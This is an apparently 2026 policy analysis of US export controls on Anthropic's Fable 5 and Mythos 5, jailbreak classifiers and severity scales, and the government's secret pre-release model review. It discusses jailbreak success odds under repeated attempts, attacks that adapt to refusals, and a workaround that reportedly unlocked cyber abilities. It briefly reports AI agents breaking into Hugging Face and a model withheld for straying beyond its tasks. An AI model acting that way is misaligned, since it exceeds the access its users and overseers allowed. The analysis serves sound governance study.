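Courts will still generally hear a claim that an official has violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded his statutory powers, and due process arguments have had some success in foreign investment reviews. But such cases are difficult, and the judge doesn't consider whether the decision was sensible. Cremean (2026), in an article on ECRA and AI, argues that courts will uphold export-related agency decisions. Under BIS's *Judicial review of agency action* (2020), the government may show classified material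 to the judge without the other side present. The rule itself gives nobody a right to review.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a company benefits when a court can review an agency's reasons. The government had to hand over the administrative record, the file of material behind its decision to blacklist the company. The judge called that record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By contrast, no judge ever saw the file behind the June 12 letter, if there was one. Court review doesn't guarantee a win, though. In a related case, a divided appeals court panel let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

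### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 (case number 1:26-cv-02225). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its product around Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, as quoted in NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

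Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also raised the precedent, asking in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI or any other developer.

Legion claimed that the order went beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the APA allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Section 4821's exemption from the APA would have been an obstacle to the APA claim. The ECRA claim looks stronger, since the exemption doesn't expand what the statute allows Commerce to control. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials protected by IEEPA, but Commerce had not relied on IEEPA in its letter.

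Anthropic stayed out of the case, although it was suing the government over the Pentagon blacklist at the time. It needed Lutnick's agreement to get its models back on the market, and on the day Legion sued, it said publicly that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

The suit ended without a ruling on any of this. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). Anyone who challenges a future letter could face the same difficulty, because Commerce can end a case by lifting the order before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

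### How a power over exports became a power over domestic sales

Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from its foreign users. The deemed-export rule barred Anthropic from selling to foreigners in the United States as well as those abroad, and each mistake risked a criminal penalty.

Export rules rarely keep goods off the domestic market. A ban on shipping a chip to China leaves its maker free to sell the same chip in Texas. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, describe export frameworks as "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A public chatbot, by contrast, is a single service shared by anonymous users all over the world.

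The June 26 letter took Commerce further into the domestic market by listing the organisations that could have Mythos 5 again. An export law had become a way of choosing which American organisations could use an American product. An American organisation whose users were all citizens had never needed a licence under the June 12 letter, but in practice it got Mythos 5 back only if it was on the list.

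This power over home sales depends on developers not verifying their users' nationality. A developer that did so could comply with an is-informed letter and keep serving Americans, provided it also kept the model away from its own foreign staff. The government would then need another legal basis to take the model off the domestic market. Verification would cost money and deter some customers, but after June developers have good reason to consider it.

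## What did the government have to be satisfied of?

US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. This condition did not specify how much safer the models had to be or who would measure it. Officials have never published an answer, but Lutnick's letters, Anthropic's promises and a few test results suggest part of it.

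### The tests in Lutnick's letters

Lutnick wrote in a June 26 letter that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). In the passages reporters have quoted, he didn't say which safeguards he meant or what made them appropriate.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them. Axios reported that Commerce had already evaluated diversion risks before the June 26 letter. Lutnick therefore probably applied the same test both times, first to a list of known American users and then to the whole world.

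That test concerned foreign military intelligence, so it fits poorly with Amazon's complaint, which was about what Fable 5 would do for anyone with an account. A better classifier does not stop a Chinese intelligence officer from signing up under a false name, but it makes the account less useful to him. Officials could reasonably count that as a lower risk, but the result then depends on how good the classifier is, and Lutnick gave no figure for that.

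The word "now" suggests that something had changed since June 12. For Fable 5, the change was probably the new classifier. Anthropic has described no comparable change to Mythos 5, yet the licence requirement ended for that model too. Most likely, officials expected Anthropic to keep consulting them about who could use it, which the company did.

According to Kessler, CAISI did the technical assessment. Neither CAISI nor BIS appears to have published its evaluation of the models that Commerce restricted or the ones it released.

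In a June 18 letter, four House members asked for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the order (Office of Congressman Liccardo, 2026). They also asked for the criteria for restoring access, according to a press release from Congressman Liccardo's office. When the controls ended, Fox Business still could not tell which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. In August, senators asked the administration for its "public process and standards" for restricting frontier models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

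The government evidently did not require Fable 5 to be jailbreak-proof. The model came back with a small failure rate, which Anthropic disclosed, even for the one technique the company had just worked on. Anthropic had warned in June that a standard strict enough to catch Fable 5 "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to every frontier developer. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks what degree of imperfection is acceptable, and officials haven't said.

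### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick also relied on promises. Sobhan lists three from the June 30 letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic published four commitments the same day, which overlap with those three.

| Subject | In Lutnick's letter | In Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | Detect and address security risks proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell officials, and let them test the new safeguards |
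| Future models | Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help |
| Misuse | Report any malicious activity | Notify officials of significant misuse patterns, and share threat reports before publication |
| Research | None reported | Set up dedicated teams and supply computing power for government testing |
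| Industry rules | None reported | Work towards a shared, voluntary standard |

Lutnick expects reports of "any" malicious activity, while Anthropic promises to report "significant" misuse. Anthropic's version is more practical, since a company with a huge number of users would swamp the government if it reported every attempted crime. But it also lets Anthropic decide which misuse is significant enough to report. Early access is similarly limited to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic doesn't say who judges whether a model does.

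Anthropic has also not said how many days of early access officials will get, how quickly it will notify them or how much computing power it will supply. Without those numbers, it would be hard for officials to prove a breach or for Anthropic to prove compliance. It is unclear how much the company conceded in June, because by its own description the list of promises mixes new proposals with work it was already doing.

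However, Lutnick can also bring the controls back without proving a breach if circumstances change, including in ways Anthropic does not control. For example, he could do so if someone outside the company found a serious jailbreak, even if Anthropic had kept every promise.

### How good was the new classifier?

The best-known evidence is Anthropic's statement that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it said, the model may reveal some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

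The result is good but narrow. Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to catch the behaviour that Amazon had reported, so it was likely to do well on this test. The figure doesn't cover other techniques. Anthropic also didn't say how many attempts it made or how much they varied, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the figure is.

Anthropic also argues that the original finding was never dangerous. It tested less capable models, and several of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

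Some outside specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on the Wassenaar Arrangement, read third-party research on Fable 5's safeguards and concluded that the model had been doing ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Defenders need an AI system to fix bugs and test the repairs, she wrote, adding, "That is not a guardrail bypass." Anthropic had given her the research, so she may not have seen everything the government had. The specialists who signed the open letter that week thought Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so.

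Fox Business gave an opposing and much more alarming account, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that is true, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models misses the point, because it covers only what Amazon's researchers happened to obtain, and they might have obtained far more if they had asked. No one seems to have published evidence for this claim, but officials would have had good reason to keep such evidence secret, so its absence from the public record is only weak evidence against the claim.

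An independent tester could have settled the matter, and CAISI was the natural candidate. Anthropic writes that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have said this itself. The US official who recalled CAISI and the NSA turning down Anthropic's first changes also told Axios that the government tested the jailbreak itself once it was clear the issue needed attention.

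CAISI may well have liked the final version of the safeguards, which would be consistent with both accounts. But if its researchers also thought the safeguards in place on June 12 were "extraordinarily strong", it is hard to see how an assessment from the same centre supported an order that took the model offline. Perhaps they admired the safeguards as a whole but worried about one gap. The phrase isn't a measurement, and the public has it only from the company under review. I read it as decent evidence that CAISI's testers ended up satisfied, but weak evidence of anything more.

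The stronger protection made the product worse for some customers, but Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, describes an update to a different classifier that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Evidently, a developer can remove much of the blocking after a launch if it thinks the blocked requests were harmless.

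Anthropic had said on June 30 that it would adjust the cyber classifiers too over the following weeks, so officials tested a version that was soon going to change. The company promised to let the government test safeguards that it builds in response to jailbreaks, but did not explicitly promise the same for safeguards that it later relaxes.

### What does a 99% block rate mean?

Suppose that a classifier blocks each attempt with a probability of exactly 99%, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that it blocks 100 attempts in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is therefore

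1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

At a block rate of about 99%, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 69 tries. Small differences in the block rate change the result a lot. At 99.9%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls to about 10%. Anthropic's phrase "over 99%" is consistent with both rates.

Assuming that attempts are independent could overstate or understate the attacker's chances. A classifier that blocks a prompt once will probably block it again, so repeating it 100 times gains the attacker little. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, and it might close the account long before the hundredth attempt. But newer attacks use a model's refusals to improve the next attempt, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A skilled team's hundredth try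 may therefore be much more likely to work than its first.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers are among the most skilled at jailbreaking models, suggest how much skill matters. According to CNAS, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic reports in its Fable 5 documentation that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out on its own. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so the institute's version presumably unlocked a narrower range of behaviour.

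A block rate also doesn't reflect how severe each failure is. Suppose one classifier lets through 1 in 100 harmful requests, each revealing a bug that any free scanning tool would find. Another lets through only 1 in 10,000, but each of those yields a working attack on the software that runs a power grid. Most people would prefer the first classifier despite its much worse block rate. Officials can't decide what block rate is good enough until they have some way to assess the severity of what gets through.

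### Anthropic's severity scale

The two sides had begun to discuss this while the models were still offline. According to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026), they were looking for common benchmarks for how far a jailbreak bypassed the safeguards, what capabilities it exposed and what the practical consequences were. On June 30, Anthropic outlined a scale it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

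Anthropic later published a fuller version called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a level.

| Criterion | Question | Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|
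| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further than weaker models already could |
| Breadth | On how many distinct offensive tasks does it work? | One borderline behaviour, covering several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does it take to turn the technique into a running attack? | No details given |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | No details given |

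Capability gain matters most, because a finding that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would be rated CJS-0. Otherwise, its discoverability score could have been open to dispute. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores low, but if several companies really found a way past Fable 5 within days of its launch, it can't have been very hard to find.

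Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much a particular jailbreak helps criminals, who can always use something else. But the tools available to everyone else include competitors' models, so a company can get a better score because the rest of the industry is careless. If a rival released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, the scores for many jailbreaks of Fable 5 would drop to zero, though nobody would be any safer. Officials who worry about the total amount of hacking might not accept that, and in June they didn't seem very interested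 in the argument that other models could do the same.

Other parts of the scale are stricter on developers. An assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it, for example, when a flaw will take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous in combination with other known flaws.

CNAS proposes a different set of criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion are close to Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks" means how dangerous the released information is. Depth has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's scale. It measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also through a long task the model carries out on its own. This seems worth knowing about a model that companies use for hours of unattended work.

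The larger difference is who judges a jailbreak's severity. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and judge its severity themselves. Anthropic explains how to score a jailbreak but does not appear to name an independent scorer. That is a serious omission if developers behave as Gleave describes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the big developers before release. In his experience, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

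If this scale had been used in June, Anthropic would have scored the Amazon finding at zero. An official who believed that the workaround exposed Mythos 5's full abilities would have given it the top score for capability gain. The scale would have helped by showing exactly where they disagreed, but someone would still have had to run the tests and be believed.

A severity score also doesn't determine the response. CNAS recommends stronger responses for higher risks, from a simple repair to identity checks for users and, at most, cutting off public access. In its June 30 outline, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but did not say at what severity level it would take a model offline. Amodei and the officials had fallen out over that question. Anthropic calls the longer version an early draft, and the government does not seem to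 have adopted it or any other scale.

### Tests, promises and trust

Officials who say they are satisfied may mean that a product passed a test, that a company made acceptable promises, or that they trust the company. In June they probably meant a mixture of all three.

A test result describes a product as it was on the day of the test. Tests are useful largely because others can repeat them and may get a different result. But a result goes out of date when Anthropic changes the classifier or someone devises a new attack.

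Promises concern what the company will do later, so nobody can check them at release. The government seems to have relied mainly on promises for Mythos 5, since Lutnick let that model return without any publicly described improvement to its safeguards. For Fable 5, officials also insisted on technical changes.

Officials have to rely on trust for whatever the tests and promises don't cover, and many of their complaints to reporters were about trust. One told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and now regretted it: "They screwed us." The same official complained that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable 5 anyway, although Anthropic holds that every frontier model can be jailbroken. David Sacks said Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic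 meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

Anthropic's relations with the government also improved for partly personal reasons, which did not make Fable 5 any harder to jailbreak. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction. A US official told Axios that Anthropic had eventually understood it needed to be on the same side as the government.

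Trust is still a legitimate consideration, because no test can cover a jailbreak that nobody has found yet, and the way a company handles one warning is evidence of how it will handle the next. If Anthropic did at first dismiss Amazon's report, as officials claim and people close to the company deny, the officials were right to take that into account. But another developer can't learn much from the result. It could copy Anthropic's classifier and sign the same commitments, and still not know whether officials would like it.

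## How does the government review a model before release, and what can the public see?

On June 2, ten days before the controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set an August 1 deadline for officials to design a voluntary review of new models. On paper, this gave developers a more orderly route than the one Anthropic took. Officials met the deadline, but the White House decided not to publish the design. The public can read the order and detailed reporting on one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Other information comes mostly from people who attended a meeting where photography was banned.

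### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 establishes the review. Paragraph (a), as published on the White House website, requires officials to build a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

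A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify under this text. The order also gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian standards body, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers a significant choice. The firm expects this to cause trouble abroad, because a foreign developer that gives its model to an American signals intelligence agency may alarm its own government.

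Under paragraph (b), developers who take part can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Journalists often misreport this. Breaking Defense (2026) placed the period before publication, and an Associated Press story, in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to hospitals and power companies on October 1. The government can have it from September 1, and the public might get it on October 2 or in late December.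 The order therefore sets no limit on the time between the government's first access and general release. It also has no provision for a review that is unfinished after 30 days.

Under paragraph (c), section 3 does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The paragraph doesn't remove any authority that officials have from elsewhere, although a White House official later cited the order as barring any such requirement, according to Axios. Section 5(a) preserves the powers that Congress has given to agencies, and Commerce claimed one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't sue under it if a review overran.

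### How voluntary is it?

Developers can decline a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline, or if reviews are too short to find the risks. Developers have some reason to hesitate, since they would be handing over an unreleased product and might face probing questions about its design and training data. A federal collection of such material would also be an attractive target for hackers.

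After June 12, however, staying out of the review looked riskier. The review and the export controls are legally separate, but the same administration had used both within two weeks, and the head of BIS told Congress in July that developers had taken note. Ropes & Gray warned of a milder pressure, in which voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined. Companies that decline may then face informal pressure or damage to their reputation.

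Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, thinks developers have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she writes that companies might also benefit from being able to tell customers their model had completed the government's security review. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the administration's case-by-case interventions as a "shadow AI policy" whose rules are never spelled out.

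The law does not require developers to take part in the review. A developer could release a model without telling the government first and would not have broken the order, but developers may find a government request hard to refuse.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before Anthropic's models went offline, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It had not originally planned to restrict access, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Then the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' source said the request was due to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to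 be sure the safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on Wednesday, June 24. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it, according to Axios, although the review does not officially approve models. Altman told his staff about the limited preview the same day. In a memo on Thursday, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported.

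The preview began on Friday, June 26. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That is milder than what Altman had told his staff in his memo, because a company can share a list of names without asking for approval of each one. But Altman also wrote on X that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters story in TechCentral, so the memo was probably more accurate.

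The Associated Press reported roughly 20 approved customers, none of whom OpenAI had named. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, so the total could be higher if that figure counts only Bedrock users. The Next Web (2026) called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. That may be true of a launch, but the administration had approved a list of organisations for Anthropic's earlier Mythos model.

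OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default", because it thought the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It complied because it thought this was the best way to release to everyone else within weeks.

OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. In its tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the flagship version, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "critical" level in its own risk policy. It acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for "a phased release". The announcement therefore gives two reasons for the restriction, but if Politico was right about the original plan, the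 government's request was the decisive one.

CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and late that night the company announced a public launch for Thursday. Repeating the news, Holmberg (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had cleared the model. A White House official rejected this description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

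The official was right about the law, but the statement is hard to reconcile with the government's involvement. White House offices had asked for the restriction, a Commerce Department centre had run the tests, and OpenAI lifted the restriction only after further meetings with officials. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, had complained in June about "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out".

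This also differed somewhat from the review the order describes. Officials hadn't finished the framework, nobody has reported that the NSA's director designated GPT-5.6 as a covered model, and CAISI did the known testing. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process.

### Five questions about the case

De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle. She judges a review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. She wrote the questions for the August framework, but they can also be applied to a real case, GPT-5.6.

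| De Mooy's question | Answer for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| How long can the review last? | No published limit; the preview lasted 13 days |
| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Roughly 20 unnamed customers; no published criteria |
| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | Argue with officials, or release the model anyway and take the risk |
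| What will the public be told, and when? | Whatever OpenAI, the White House and unnamed sources chose to say |

The term "Mythos-like" has some meaning, since OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while producing only about a third as much text. But another developer would not know how close to Mythos its own model could come before officials took an interest. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict this before it finishes training.

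The length of the review depends on which start date is used. Officials had been looking at OpenAI's plans since before June 12, so by the broadest measure the process took at least 27 days. Under the order's terms, the 30-day period would have ended when the partners got the model on June 26. Altman had told staff he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". The release did come around then, but customers could not have relied on that date when making plans. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why.

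She calls the choice of organisations an industrial policy without accountability. Her figure of roughly 100 organisations fits Lutnick's list for Mythos 5 better than the GPT-5.6 preview, but her complaint applies to both. A security company on OpenAI's list had almost two weeks with a tool its competitors could not buy. A small firm or a university research group would have had no obvious way to ask to be included.

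De Mooy wants every review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as permission to proceed, limited deployment or a fixed-length delay, with written reasons and the option to appeal to another authority. The White House's position on GPT-5.6 leaves no room for an appeal, because OpenAI had nothing to challenge if officials never made a decision.

De Mooy would classify specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The public learned all three about GPT-5.6's review, at least roughly, though much of the information came from leaks.

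### A framework that companies had to memorise

On Monday, August 3, the White House said the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the final version with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not intend to release it publicly and had not said whether foreign governments could be trusted partners.

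People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios. A covered frontier model is closed-source, meaning its developer doesn't release the weights, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems.

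The reported definition also seems looser than the order called for. Trump told officials to set a threshold for cyber capabilities, whereas "national security risks" could include almost anything. The classified benchmark may make the definition more precise, but those who attended do not seem to have found the framework very precise. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect relying on companies to recognize when they had made a new frontier model.

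Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. This is a security problem because no developer can recall weights that people have already copied, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and give it a new classifier. However, a voluntary American review would do little about Chinese open models, and reviewing only the American ones might put their developers at a disadvantage.

The companies in the room could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory, even though the scheme depends on their cooperation. Companies outside the room know even less, and Semafor reported industry concern that those companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Officials had meanwhile told AI firms of plans to hold a public event in August to promote the framework.

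*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the briefings. This may matter little for the open-source developers, since the framework exempts their models. A small company with a closed model has more reason to complain, because it may cross the threshold next year, and its larger competitors will have had months to prepare.

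Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Gold (2026) first reported their letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own AI rules without full access to the administration's.

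The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House does not appear to have released it since. The review was still voluntary on November 17, when Representative Josh Gottheimer called for a mandatory one, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### Is there a good reason for the secrecy?

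Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the exact tasks in the NSA's benchmark could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid designation. Publishing the tasks might also show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most.

Reed Albergotti defends the secrecy differently in Semafor. He grants that nobody would accept secret methods for approving medicines or secret safety tests for cars, but he thinks the government isn't hiding its method for AI, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and engineering to become safe. He argues that nobody can certify a model as safe today, so the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could help with both attack and defence, and a government would want to keep that advantage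 private.

If Albergotti is right, the review is closer to intelligence gathering than to a safety inspection, and the safety standard people ask for doesn't exist. His account fits the order rather well, since section 3 gives officials early access to a model but sets no standard it must meet. It fits the GPT-5.6 case less well, because officials who only wanted early access could have had it without asking OpenAI to limit its customers. They evidently had some idea of what would reassure them, even if they had never written it down.

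The lack of a settled method is also a weak argument for secrecy. Albergotti himself says safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes, and outside researchers can't learn from undisclosed mistakes.

De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds and classifying the tests, as export rules did for decades. A company could look up the key length at which controls applied to its encryption software, or the performance at which they applied to a computer, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, she suggests publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, along with a rough screen such as the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 1047 bill set that figure at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25.

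The comparison with encryption is limited. An engineer can read a key length off a design, but finding out how well a model hacks requires a test, and officials want to protect that test. Training compute is easier to know in advance, but De Mooy concedes that it is only a screen. A developer can stay just under the threshold, better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and relatively cheap further training can add new abilities. With a public screen, developers would therefore know whether to expect a review, which is more than OpenAI knew in June, but not how the review would turn out.

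These arguments mostly concern the benchmark. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official seemed to accept this difference, telling Axios that the administration would not share material with everyone merely because it was unclassified, but gave no security reason for withholding it. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the administration was worried about national security or simply did not want outside researchers' opinions. Publishing a deadline or the criteria for choosing partners seems unlikely to help an attacker.

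### Test results and later models

Without the framework, published test results would be the next best source of information. But De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration "reportedly" directed CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. This deserves some caution because she is citing a report, not an official announcement. If it is true, CAISI, which tested GPT-5.6, can share its findings with other officials and OpenAI but not with the model's users.

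The UK's AI Security Institute could have offered a second opinion. It had tested Fable 5 before the June launch, but at some point the administration asked American developers not to share new models with it before release. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed this request, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the claim of a reversal relies on the Telegraph's report.

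Developers sometimes volunteer information. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Fortune reported. Officials do not appear to publish a list of the models they have reviewed, so outsiders depend largely on company disclosures for later models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

Developers also set their own limits, so a restricted launch doesn't prove that the government asked for the restriction. Astra was the first model to reach the highest cybersecurity level on OpenAI's scale, but OpenAI assigns that rating itself, separately from any designation by the NSA. OpenAI also chose to hold back the next Astra model because it had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

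### Incident reports and the White House Accord

Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new framework has no process for companies to publicly report such real-world incidents when models cause them before release, according to Axios. A review that starts a month before trusted partners get a model may also come too late to prevent an accident during development.

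On October 9, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters mentioned the demand only briefly and did not say whether any law backs it, whether developers would be penalized for ignoring it, or whether the public would see the reports.

The administration has also relied on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in late September, according to the Associated Press. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on December 3 and announced deadlines. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping their models out of systems they should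 not access. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for these controls, and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

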